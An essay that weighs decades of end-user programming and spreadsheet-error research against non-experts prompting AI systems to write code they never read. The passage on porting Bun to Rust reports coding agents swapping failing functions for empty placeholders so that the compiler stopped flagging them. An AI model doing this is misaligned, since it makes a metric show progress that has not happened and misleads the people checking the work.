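# Natural language as a programming interface: does the history of end-user programming predict whether non-experts can safely specify AI-generated code?

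## Specifying and checking a program without reading code

End-user programming means writing programs for one's own work rather than as a profession. Examples include an accountant's spreadsheet, a teacher's grading sheet and a rule that files incoming e-mail. The practice is old and widespread. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, cites a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries. Researchers have studied the errors in such programs for decades.

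In a newer practice alongside end-user programming, people describe a program in ordinary language and an AI system writes it, usually in code they never read. Many are non-experts, who may know their own field well but have no training in programming. The history of end-user programming might predict how they will fare, or it might mislead. Finding out requires a close look at what people do when they describe the program they want.

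Ko and colleagues define a program as a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. Because the inputs can vary, a program will later run on values its author has not seen, so checking today's output covers only one case.

The same survey defines end-user programming by purpose, not skill. A research scientist with years of coding experience is an end-user programmer when she writes a script for her own analysis. A beginner who builds a web page for somebody else has started to move away from end-user programming. Ko and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree. As more people come to rely on a program, its author has to plan for more kinds of use, and design and testing become more important.

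### Natural-language programming and vibe coding

In natural-language programming, a person describes in ordinary language what a computer should do, and a system turns the description into a program. Researchers built such systems long before large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, made the practice common. Shortly after ChatGPT launched in 2022, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy posted that "English is the hot new programming language," according to the magazine Communications of the ACM.

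In a February 2025 post, Karpathy gave the name "vibe coding" to one form of this, in which a person builds software by prompting an AI system and judges the result by running it, reading little or none of the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, reprints the post. Karpathy wrote that he accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back into the tool without comment. When the tool could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

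Karpathy is an experienced programmer who was choosing not to read the code. By late March, Fortune (2025) was describing vibe coding as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites, and those people don't have the option of reading it. The term also spread to programmers who let an LLM write all their code but still review it. *Vibe Coding* calls that practice agentic programming, on the grounds that its consequences differ. In a retrospective reproduced in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy recalled that the models of early 2025 were so weak that people mostly used vibe coding for fun projects and demonstrations.

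*Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) is the first empirical study of the practice, based on about eight and a half hours of video of programmers talking aloud as they worked. The programmers prompted, skimmed the generated code, tried out the application and sometimes edited the code by hand. They still relied on their expertise to decide what information to give the AI system, to evaluate code quickly and to know when to take over. Everyone recorded had programming expertise, and the study describes a kind of checking that a non-expert cannot do.

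### The four jobs of a person who orders a program

In a hypothetical case, the treasurer of an eighty-member rowing club keeps the accounts in a ledger and is tired of answering emails about unpaid fees. She asks an AI system for a web page where members can see what they owe. A few minutes later she has one, with a login screen she did not ask for.

A user who doesn't read the code has four jobs, though she may not know it: stating what she wants, recognising how the system interpreted the request, judging whether the output is right, and noticing what nobody mentioned.

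The treasurer stated what she wants in one sentence. That sentence is her specification, a statement of what a program must and must not do. A specification can be in words, examples or formal notation. For professional work, Ko and colleagues distinguish requirements, which concern how a program should behave in the world, from design specifications, which concern how it works inside. The treasurer states only requirements and leaves the design to the AI system. According to the survey, people who program for themselves rarely write their requirements down. They often discover them while building, and they may not be conscious of some of them.

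Recognising the system's interpretation is difficult because every short request leaves things open. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that affects whether the program does what its user wants. The colour of the page is probably not such a choice, but the meaning of "owe" is, since it could cover a member's whole unpaid balance or only the overdue part, and the system has to pick one. If the page is labelled "overdue on 1 March", the treasurer can see which reading she got and correct it. If it shows only a number, the two readings may agree for nearly every member in the week she looks and diverge after the next invoices go out.

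To judge the output, she needs what testers call an oracle, a way to determine whether a given output is right. Her ledger is a good oracle for the totals. It shows that she charged a member £120 for the season and £30 for a boat rack, and that he has paid £50, so the page should show £100. She could check all eighty members' totals in an evening.

She might still make mistakes when checking the program. In the spreadsheet studies that Ko and colleagues review, 5% to 23% of end-user programmers' judgments about values were wrong, and people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Overconfidence rose when a tool showed computed values immediately but gave no sign of whether they were correct. A finished-looking page that appears within minutes also gives quick feedback without showing whether the program is correct.

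In this case, nobody mentioned who may see whose debts. This is a matter of access control, the rules in a program that decide who may read or change which data. If asked, the treasurer would say at once that members should see only their own debts. But she can't tell from her own account whether the program follows that rule, because her account rightly shows all eighty balances and looks the same whether or not members can see each other's.

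She could borrow a member's login, which would reveal an obvious fault such as a page that lists everybody, but would not reveal subtler ones. Suppose the address of member 17's page ends in 17. If the program checks that visitors have logged in but not who they are, any logged-in member can change the 17 to 18 and read the next member's debts. The program might also send all eighty balances to every member's browser and display only the correct one, in which case any member could read the rest with the browser's built-in inspection tools. A professional developer would look for both faults in the code, or in the traffic between browser and server.

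An AI system may well write the right rule without being asked, but the treasurer can't tell from her screen whether it has. *Vibe Coding* warns that applications made this way can often expose sensitive information.

### What coding agents can do in late 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps. One common measure of these agents is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines it as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. In May 2026, as agents became too capable for its existing tasks, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours with those tasks were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),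 found further rapid gains that were also getting harder to measure.

A simple members' page is a small job by this standard. But METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a computer can score, and the treasurer's request is neither well specified nor easy to score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a similar gap in the November update: progress remained exponential on some tasks where a machine can check success, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models,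 including those two recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Experts can now hand over large amounts of work to AI where checking is strong. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and its core was written in the programming language Zig until 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving 535,496 lines of that code to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, with up to 64 copies working at once. He estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year.

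Sumner's confidence in the result had several sources, most of which existed before he wrote a prompt. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million assertions, which are small checks that the program behaves as expected. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could run unchanged against the new code. Sumner deleted and skipped no tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. He could also use the old code as a reference, because he had asked for a close translation in which each new file matched an old one. The Rust compiler, which won't build code that breaks the language's rules, produced about 16,000 errors at one stage, and the agents used them as a list of things to fix.

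Sumner also had at least two other copies of Claude review each change. These reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught faults in code that compiled and looked plausible. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read much of the old and new code side by side.

Even so, the agents misinterpreted one plain instruction. Sumner asked them to get all the "crates", Rust's units of code, to compile, and they took this to mean they could replace the failing functions with empty placeholders. Anyone watching only the number of compiler errors would have seen steady progress. But Sumner was reading the output, and he changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds.

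The port also introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after it). In one, an update step was inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the step didn't run there and a live-reload feature broke in certain cases, though it worked in the developers' own builds. The team fixed all 19 regressions, and the Rust version became the stable release on 20 August (Bun, 2026).

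The treasurer's position differs from Sumner's in nearly every way. "Rewrite Bun in Rust" is a shorter request than hers, but it leaves less open because the old program and its tests already define what the new one must do. Her ledger serves a similar purpose for the totals, but for access control she has no earlier page to compare with and no tests, and she cannot read the code. She could ask a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's work, which would take little effort and might well help. But she would have to think of doing this, and if the two systems gave conflicting answers, she would have no independent way to decide between them.

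### What "safely" means, and what an older record can predict

Whether a program is safe depends on how much harm its faults could do, who would suffer it and whether anyone could undo it. Safety cannot require a program to be free of faults, since even a skilled engineer with a million assertions let 19 through. If the treasurer's page overcharges a member, she can refund him, but if it shows him his neighbour's debts, she cannot undo the disclosure, and the neighbour never agreed to take that risk. A non-expert specifies a program safely when the faults she is likely to miss would do little damage, or damage that she herself would suffer and could repair. *Vibe Coding* similarly recommends the practice for disposable software used only by its author, or by a close group who understand and accept the risks.

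End-user programming could harm other people before AI-generated code existed. Ko and colleagues mention software that end users set up to monitor non-critical medical conditions, which can cause unnecessary pain or discomfort to those who rely on it. But for the older record to predict what happens with AI-generated code, the people, their tasks and the sources of their errors should match, as well as the possible harm.

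The end-user programmers in earlier research are fairly similar to the non-experts who now use AI to generate code. Ko and colleagues list accountants, teachers, managers and health care workers among them, though their survey also covers scientists and system administrators with considerable programming skill.

Writing a spreadsheet formula is only partly like specifying a program for an AI system. The person writing the formula has to judge the result and notice omissions, as the treasurer does, but hardly has to work out how the machine interpreted it, because a spreadsheet computes the formula exactly as typed. An AI system chooses among possible meanings of a request, so the person needs a way to find out which one it chose.

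The sources of error differ more. Many spreadsheet errors begin as the author's own slip, such as a reference to the wrong cell, so error rates measured in spreadsheets do not translate directly to generated code. A fault in generated code may come from a choice that the request left open or from a mistake by the model. *Vibe Coding* points out that a later request for a new feature can also introduce errors into parts of the program that should have stayed the same. Overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because it arises when a person looks at a result and decides to trust it, whoever or whatever wrote the program.

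Non-experts were also once more limited in what they could build. In interview studies that Ko and colleagues cite, people who wanted web applications could picture simple ones but could not imagine how to turn the idea into a working program. Many such projects presumably ended there without exposing anyone's data, whereas the treasurer had her page in a few minutes.

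## Early experiments with instructions written in English

The treasurer left out the rule about who may see whose debts because it seemed obvious to her. Researchers were already asking in the 1970s how much people leave out when they write procedures, though no computer of the time could have acted on what they wrote. *Natural language programming* (Miller, 1981) describes an experiment at IBM in which 14 college students unfamiliar with computers wrote procedures in English for six problems, for someone else to follow. The experiment tested the idea that people with no training in programming could do it if computers accepted everyday language. An earlier report, *Programming in Natural English* (Miller and Becker), covered the same six problems.

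Each student played a clerk in a company's personnel office, which kept three files. The salary file gave each employee's name, hourly wage, hours worked in the last pay period and the amount deducted each period for savings bonds. The personal file gave name, employee number, age and marital status. The job file gave job title, year of hire and the supervisor's rating. It listed people by employee number, so a clerk who had only a name first had to look up the number in the personal file.

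The students received six requests from management. For each request, they typed instructions of at least five steps that another person, such as a new clerk, could follow to carry it out. The training stressed detail, especially about the basis for any decision. The exercise took about four hours on average, including half an hour of training.

Miller worked out the possible methods for each problem, then scored each student's text by matching it to one method and counting the actions it left out.

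| Request | Files needed | Actions omitted by the 14 students |
|---|---|---|
| List photographers rated superior | Job | 1 |
| List employees over 50 who make more than $8 an hour | Salary, personal | 1 |
| List employees aged 64 or more with at least 20 years of experience | Personal, job | 13 |
| List technicians making $6 an hour or more, and unmarried employees making less than $6 | All three | 54 |
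| List each employee's wages for the last pay period | Salary | 17 |
| Enter a new employee's details | All three | 16 |

On the fourth problem, the students omitted almost four actions each. They often forgot the steps for getting between the salary file and the job file, which requires going through the personal file. The wage problem needs only one file and one multiplication, yet students left out finding the hourly pay or multiplying it by the hours. Miller thought they were unwilling to spell out what felt to them like a single action, or were careless about it.

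He also considered the possibility that, on the harder problems, the students had not worked out a full solution in any language. His data could not settle the matter. This matters in practice because a machine that understands English better helps people who know the procedure but express it loosely more than it helps people who have no procedure in mind. The students' behaviour fits either account. They started typing almost at once, hardly revised anything and told the experimenters that such straightforward problems needed little explanation.

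### Where a literal machine goes wrong

One student's answer to the second problem works well as instructions for a person but poorly as instructions for a machine. The clerk is to go to the personal file and "Make a list of all employees over 50". The clerk then takes this list to the salary file, lists the people on it who make more than $8 an hour, and alphabetizes the final list.

A new clerk could easily follow this instruction, but a machine could misapply it. The personal file holds two numbers for each person, an employee number and an age, and the instruction does not specify which must be over 50. A machine that compared employee numbers would produce an alphabetical list of the wrong people. The omission was common. In the four problems that involved searching, between 70% and 94% of the tests that students wrote gave a value and left the reader to infer what it was a value of.

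Miller also showed two lines from one of the texts to about two dozen people with no training in programming. The first line was an instruction to see if a person's age was greater than 50, and the second was an instruction to write his name on a list. Taken literally, the second line applies to everyone, whatever their age. When Miller asked what to do about a person who was not over 50, almost everyone answered that of course you go on to the next one. The text didn't include that instruction, so they relied on what one always does in such situations.

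None of the 14 students wrote down what should happen when a condition failed, which programmers do, usually with the word "else". None of them described the data before using it, although most programming languages of the time required this. They also made no provision for exceptions, such as an employee who appears in one file but is missing from another. At most 9% of the commands in the English texts controlled which step came next, against 22% in programs by Stanford students that Miller used for comparison.

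The texts also depended heavily on context. To understand 42% of references to data, a reader needed information from outside the step containing the reference, and for 24% the preceding step was not enough either. Vocabulary would be less of a problem, because Miller found that the students used only 610 different words in 84 texts and mostly used them in the same way.

Miller named three obstacles that were larger than he had expected: semantics, world knowledge and style. Semantics was a problem because a word's meaning depended on what came before it. World knowledge was the shared experience from which people knew to go on to the next person. By style he meant the order in which people put things. A program typically sets out its conditions first and places the action deep inside them, whereas people state the main action and add qualifications afterwards. In an example Miller made up,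 a worker is told to pack large red Christmas decorations twelve to a box, and learns only in the last line to pack just the unbroken ones. A machine that executed the lines in order would have sealed the boxes before reaching that condition.

Miller concluded that the technology for programming in unrestricted English did not exist and probably would not for several years. He doubted that such an interface would turn anyone into a programmer even if it existed.

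The experiment used fourteen students and one imaginary office, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. The omission counts also need careful reading, because the students were writing for a person, who does not need to be told to go on to the next record. Many of the omissions were therefore sensible, and would be errors only in instructions for a machine without common knowledge. The experiment is more relevant to current AI systems than its age suggests, because people who prompt these systems also write as if the reader shares their background.

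### "And", "or" and "not"

Small logical words also cause trouble. In an earlier experiment, Miller (1974) asked non-programmers to arrange English-like commands into programs that sorted names by the letters in them. They did worse when a name could meet either of two conditions than when it had to meet both, and worse when a test involved negation. In the personnel office, the "either" problem was the one with 54 omissions, but it was also the only search that needed all three files, so the "or" may not have caused them.

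Pane, Ratanamahatana and Myers (2001) returned to the subject in *Studying the Language and Structure in Non-Programmers' Solutions to Programming Problems*. In one study, fifth-grade pupils explained how the video game Pac-Man should behave. In another, children and adults described operations on tables of data. The researchers presented the tasks largely in pictures so that their own wording would not suggest an answer. Participants often wrote rules for what should happen when an event occurs, where many programming languages would require a sequence of commands. They also preferred to handle a whole group of objects at once. Miller's students had the same preference, with at least 85% of their tests covering all the records in a file together rather than one at a time.

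Pane and colleagues also examined how people used "and", "or" and "not", which can mean different things in conversation and in a program. "And" could join two conditions or introduce the next action. "Then" often meant "next" rather than "in that case".

If the rowing club's treasurer asks for a list of members in the junior and veteran squads, she wants everyone in either squad. A program that treats "and" as a logical operator searches for people who belong to both, and probably finds nobody. An empty list looks wrong, but a request for "members who are not juniors or veterans" is more dangerous, because a program that applies "not" only to "juniors" will include the veterans, and the resulting list may look plausible.

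### The Natural Language Computer

While Miller was studying what people write, Alan Biermann and Bruce Ballard at Duke University built a system that could execute some of it. *Toward Natural Language Computation* (1980) describes this system, the Natural Language Computer (NLC), which carried out typed English commands on tables of numbers. Two rules made the task manageable. Users could refer only to what was on the screen, such as rows, columns and entries, so they couldn't mention passengers or reservations. They also had to begin every sentence with an imperative verb.

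The system processed each command in stages. The first looked up each word and listed its possible meanings, allowing for typing errors. For "Add y to thee zero entries", it listed "the", "these", "three" and several other candidates for "thee". A parser then looked for a combination that made a meaningful sentence, and a further stage worked out which numbers on the screen the noun phrases referred to. Finally, the system did the arithmetic and updated the display, marking every changed number with an asterisk and every number used in the calculation with an apostrophe. This typically took two seconds. If the result was not what the user meant, the command "backup" undid it.

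The paper's opening example shows why the display mattered. The user fills a table with the rows (1, 4, −7), (2, 3, 1) and (4, 2, 2), and types a command to add each column to column 1 of an empty answer table. Many people would expect the column totals (7, 9 and −4). The system instead adds the three columns together entry by entry, which gives the row totals (−2, 6 and 8). Both are reasonable readings of the English, but a user who sees −2 in the first row knows immediately which one the system used.

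Users could also name a sequence of commands and run it later on other tables, but here the display gave less protection because the user had checked the commands on only one table. The example's sample table has as many rows as columns, so both sets of totals fit into an answer table with three rows. On a table of three rows and five columns, one set has three numbers and the other has five. Biermann and Ballard note that the tables must have appropriate dimensions, but the sample calculation would not have shown a user this requirement.

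Twenty-three students taking their first programming course were paid to try the system in April 1979, in an experiment that Biermann, Ballard and Sigmon published in 1983. Each student sat alone with the terminal, and the experimenters discussed only the running of the test with them. A student typically spent 35 minutes on a written tutorial, 15 on practice exercises and 50 on a problem. The students also attempted the same problems in PL/C, the programming language of their course.

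The students typed 1,581 sentences while solving their problems, and the NLC processed 81% of them immediately and correctly. It rejected the other 300 or so, about half because of its own limitations and half because of the students' mistakes. Only eight of the words they typed were missing from its vocabulary of just over 300, but grammar caused more trouble. For example, the system could double each entry in the first column but not the first entry in each column, and it did not accept "please".

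Biermann, Rodman and colleagues add in *Interactive Natural Language Problem Solving* (1983) that the users were quite satisfied and that results of such tests depend heavily on how much training people get. These students had nearly an hour of training and were already learning to program. The 81% is the share of sentences that the machine carried out as asked, so it doesn't measure whether the students asked for everything the problem required.

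By then the NLC also accepted spoken commands, and the same paper describes plans for it to guess words that the speech recogniser missed. For example, in a command to double row or column nine and add column four to it, the recogniser might miss whether the user said "row" or "column". The system could then supply "column", since people add columns to columns more often than to rows. If the user had recently been adding columns to rows, it would supply "row" instead. The user would not know the system had guessed, and the only protection was to check the numbers and type or say "backup".

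### Dijkstra's objection and the replies to it

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) thought programming in natural language was misguided. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he granted that machines carry out even obviously mistaken instructions. Programming languages had reduced the harm, because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. Using English was meant to go further by shifting more of the work to the machine.

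Dijkstra replied that the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided, because communicating across the interface is also work. A badly chosen interface can add work for both sides. He cited the history of mathematics, which he said stagnated while people did it in words and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole introduced symbols. He argued that a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. In his view, what people call the naturalness of their native language is the ease with which they can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

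He offered no experiments, and he called his closing prediction a gut feeling: machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to build as to use. He also guessed that refining English into a usable interface might take a few thousand years. Language models have since shown that he was wrong about the difficulty of building such machines. His argument about nonsense has held up better. When Bun was ported, the Rust compiler rejected thousands of faulty passages that no reader of plain English would have noticed. But checking that a program obeys a formal language's rules doesn't establish that it answers the right question. A spreadsheet formula can be valid and still add up the wrong column.

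Biermann and Ballard cite Dijkstra among the sceptics and answer three objections. Critics said that users would have to learn a vast list of phrases the machine happened to accept, which would be harder than learning a programming language. The answer was the NLC's two simple rules, and the 81% gives it some support. Critics also said that English would be too wordy. Biermann and Ballard respond with a procedure from a programming textbook, written in about ten English sentences and again as a considerably longer program in the language PL/I.

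The remaining objection, that English is vague, is closest to Dijkstra's. The NLC's designers answered that English is as precise as its user wants it to be, and they gave "Square the sixth positive entry in matrix M" as an example of a command in which vagueness did not appear to be a problem. But which positive entry is sixth depends on whether one counts along the rows or down the columns. In another of the paper's examples, the first five entries of a table are its first row, which shows that the NLC counted along the rows. A user who meant to count down the columns would not have thought her command was vague, and would have discovered the mistake only by seeing the asterisk appear beside the wrong number.

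### What remains when the machine understands English

Current language models can handle most of what defeated the machines of 1980. They accept "please", and they process the first entry in each column as easily as each entry in the first column. They work out from context which list "this list" refers to, and they can move a qualification from the last line to where it belongs in the program. They also use common knowledge, which Miller thought the least explored of his obstacles, to infer that "over 50" refers to age in a request about employees and that a search goes on to the next person when a test fails. In these respects, the omissions in the students' texts would now do little harm.

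Some of the requests given to the students have other gaps. Management asked for the wages that employees "should receive" for the last pay period. Miller expected hours multiplied by hourly pay, but the same file records a deduction for savings bonds, which somebody preparing pay packets would want subtracted. The request to enter a new employee gives his deduction as $10 a week, but the file holds deductions per pay period. If the company pays every two weeks, the correct entry is 20. Another request asks for people with 20 years of experience. The file gives only the year this company hired each person, so the search would miss a photographer who joined ten years ago after a long career elsewhere.

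The answers to these questions depend on what the company does, or on a decision it may not have made yet, so skill with English can't settle them. A model can make a good guess from what most companies do, and a coding agent with access to the payroll rules may find the answer there. If the answer isn't written down anywhere, the user has to supply it, so either the system must prompt for it or the user must notice that it is missing.

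Misinterpretations have become harder to notice in one respect. When the NLC could not interpret a sentence, it rejected it, so the student knew to reword it. A model that can interpret nearly any sentence can turn the request for wages into a working program without stopping, whether it takes "wages" to mean pay before or after deductions. A manager could see the difference by checking the new employee in the sixth problem, who earns $5 an hour and has $10 a week deducted for savings bonds. After a forty-hour week, the program would give either $200 or $190. For an employee who buys no savings bonds, both versions of the program would give the same figure.

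## Spreadsheet errors in experiments and audits

A spreadsheet leaves no such choice to the machine, but its author can still type the wrong formula or leave something out. Researchers have counted these mistakes since the 1980s, in experiments and in spreadsheets that organisations were already using.

In an early experiment, published in 1987, Brown and Gould asked nine experienced spreadsheet users at IBM to build three spreadsheets each from written descriptions, and filmed them and recorded their keystrokes. The participants thought the problems were simpler than their usual work, and they spent little time planning. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that 44% of the 27 spreadsheets had errors excluding omissions, and 63% including them, which works out to 12 and 17 spreadsheets.

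Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected many such studies. He compares them by their cell error rate, the share of cells that contain an error. A cell that is wrong only because it uses a wrong number from elsewhere does not count as an error. Across 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone on a variety of tasks, the average rate was 3.9%.

Researchers have counted errors in different ways. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists two experiments that recorded mistakes before participants could correct them, with rates of 9.3% and 21%. Others counted only cells with formulas, or only cells that link one sheet to another. Undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong on a task that Panko and Sprague deliberately made simple. The 3.9% figure is therefore only a rough guide to the errors that people leave in a small, newly built spreadsheet.

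### Slips, logic errors and omissions

Panko and Halverson divide errors that produce wrong numbers into three kinds. A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping a number or pointing at the wrong cell. A logic error is a wrong method, or a right method wrongly expressed in a formula. An omission leaves out something the calculation needs.

The simple task shows how easily people omit things. It concerned the cost of building walls, and the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on each wall, so each wall took 2 × 3 × 8, or 48, hours of labour. Omissions made up 53% of all errors, and in almost every omission the participant had left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours in a day. Someone who forgot the crew size would get 24 hours, which looks as plausible as 48. Panko thinks the wording overloaded people's memories and made omissions unusually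 common. In an experiment with a different task, 45% of errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical.

People find some of these errors much more easily than others. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko reports that inspectors who checked a spreadsheet cell by cell caught nearly 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but far fewer logic errors, omissions and slips in long formulas. Anderson planted 14 errors of varying difficulty in a spreadsheet and gave it to experienced developers. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, and fewer than 10% caught the three hardest.

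People find some errors by using a spreadsheet, but not most of them. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) describes an experiment in which Teo and Tan had people build a spreadsheet and then change some of its inputs. While doing so, the participants corrected 39% of their mechanical errors and 30% of their logic errors and omissions. They also made new errors of all three kinds.

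An omission is hard to find because no cell looks wrong, whereas a mistyped number is visible in the spreadsheet. An inspector has to know that the crew size belongs in the calculation to notice that it is missing. Most review tools cannot identify what might be missing, according to a guide from ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales.

### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

A rate of 3.9% sounds low, but a result usually depends on many cells. Let e be the probability that a given cell contains an error, so that the cell is correct with probability 1 − e. If errors in different cells are independent, the probability that all n cells are correct is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one error is therefore:

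1 − (1 − e)^n

If e is 3.9%, the chance of at least one error in 25 cells is 1 − 0.961^25, or about 63%. For 100 cells it is about 98%. Panko applies the formula to cells that feed into one another to produce a final figure, since an error in any other cell would not affect that figure.

Independence means that an error in one cell does not change the probability of an error in another. Real spreadsheets violate this in at least two ways, one of which is copying. If the 25 cells hold five formulas, each copied into five cells, the author has only five chances to make an error, and the probability of at least one falls to about 18%. But any error then appears five times. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) deals with this by counting only unique formulas, meaning those that are not copies of another. Copying can also introduce errors, because a spreadsheet adjusts the cell references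 in a copied formula and may do so in a way the author did not want.

Errors also cluster by author and by spreadsheet. Suppose half of all authors make no errors and the other half get 7.8% of cells wrong. The average is still 3.9%, but the probability that a 25-cell spreadsheet contains an error falls from 63% to about 43%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer spreadsheets.

Panko's 2000 table of experiments allows a rough check of the formula. Most of the spreadsheets in it had 25 to 50 cells. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the formula predicts that between 63% and 86% of spreadsheets that size would contain an error, but the actual share was 51%. The gap is only suggestive, because the table and the later 3.9% average don't cover exactly the same experiments, but clustering and copying would produce a gap in this direction. The formula tends to exaggerate the risk for a typical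 spreadsheet, but even 51% is a lot for spreadsheets this small.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Participants in an experiment have little reason to care about the result, and nobody will use their spreadsheets afterwards. Working spreadsheets are usually larger, and people may correct them over months of use. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports an audit of 50 working spreadsheets, some from organisations such as consulting companies and a bank, and others from the web. The auditors were students and recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training in the method. They ran two checking programs on each spreadsheet, investigated what these flagged, and then read the remaining formulas. Each spreadsheet took 3.25 hours on average to audit.

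Of the 50 spreadsheets, 47 (94%) contained errors. There were 483 separate errors, and because people had copied many of the faulty formulas, these affected 4,855 cells, or 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas. Most spreadsheets had ten or fewer errors, but one had 65.

The most common type was hard-coding, which means typing a number into a formula when it should be in its own cell. It accounted for 182 of the 483 errors. If the rowing club's treasurer types the £120 season fee into eighty formulas, every total is right until the fee changes and she misses one of the formulas. Whether hard-coding counts as an error or just a bad habit depends on the definition, which greatly affects the error rate. In later work, the same researchers put this audit's rate anywhere from 0.8% to 1.8% of formulas.

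Only 13 of the 483 errors (under 3%) were omissions, compared with 31% and 53% in Panko's two experiments. Working spreadsheets may well contain fewer omissions, but the auditors were also badly placed to find them. Experimenters have the problem statement and the correct answer, while these auditors had only the spreadsheet and no access to the person who built it. An auditor who sees three days multiplied by eight hours cannot tell that the crew had two members. Pryor similarly points out that establishing whether a spreadsheet contains errors requires a specification, which most spreadsheets don't have.

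### Objections to the rates

Powell and his colleagues do not think the literature supports a precise error rate. In their critical review, they object that researchers defined errors differently, or not at all, and used different methods to find them. Few described the spreadsheets they had examined or how they had chosen them.

As an example, they criticize a widely cited average, the cell error rate of 5.2% that Panko calculated from audits of 43 working spreadsheets. Thirty of the 43 came from one consulting firm's reviews of financial models. The firm's figure of 6.9% was the share of unique formulas about which its reviewers raised an issue with the developers. An issue is not necessarily an error, and the reviewers saw first versions, which the developers later revised six times on average. Without those 30 spreadsheets, the same calculation gives about 1.3%. Panko's 2016 table still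 includes the 30 among the spreadsheets with errors but no longer gives a cell error rate for them.

A single audit can also produce very different error rates, depending on which errors are counted and whether repeats are counted separately. Clermont and colleagues, in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008), examined three large workbooks from one company and found 1,832 errors, or 3.03% of non-empty cells. Only 241 of these were quantitative errors, or 0.4% of non-empty cells. The researchers also grouped repeats of the same error into 109 classes, and counting each class once would give a rate of about 0.2%.

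Another objection is that many errors do no harm. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 more spreadsheets from five organisations, this time discussing every suspicious formula with the spreadsheet's developer. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 proved to be errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. They then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important figure that depended on it changed.

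Of the 117 errors, 47 did not change the result, often because the formula referred to a wrong cell that held the same value as the right one. Most of the other errors changed the result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error came to over $110 million. Some developers knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had left it because it gave the right answer.

These findings weaken the claim that most spreadsheets are dangerously wrong. But a harmless error can become harmful later, because a reference to the wrong cell gives the right result only while both cells hold the same value. The researchers saw no sign that people took more care when the stakes were higher. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled staff for a medical practice, where a mistake would have been obvious and trivial, while some of the worst calculated tax liabilities in the billions for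 a financial firm.

Panko explains the low rates in two ways. First, he argues that auditors count only the errors they find. The audits he considers thorough took about a person-week per spreadsheet and found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, while the Dartmouth auditors spent a few hours on each spreadsheet. Second, he argues in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) that some auditors reported only errors that mattered. The accounting firm KPMG counted a spreadsheet as incorrect only if its errors would make a difference to decision makers, and it still found such errors in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it examined.

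The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Roughly 1% to 2.5% of cells in working spreadsheets contain an error that a careful outsider can find, though the rate varies much more between individual spreadsheets. The number of those errors that matter is far less certain, because almost nobody has measured it.

Newer publications have not changed these rates. *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), a press release from Higher Education Press, is based on a literature review, Poon, Lau and colleagues' *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (2023), rather than a new audit. The release has "critical errors" in its title but only "errors" in its text. Thorne and Collins's *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026) still gives an error rate of roughly 1% to 5% of cells, citing research from 1998 to 2008.

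Thorne and Collins show how much cell error rates leave out. They classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, and 71 were ordinary errors in formulas, data entry or data handling. Another 32 fell into categories that need not involve a wrong number, such as a file sent out with personal details in hidden rows, and a cell error rate of zero would not have prevented them. Public failures are not a representative sample, since small or embarrassing errors rarely reach the news.

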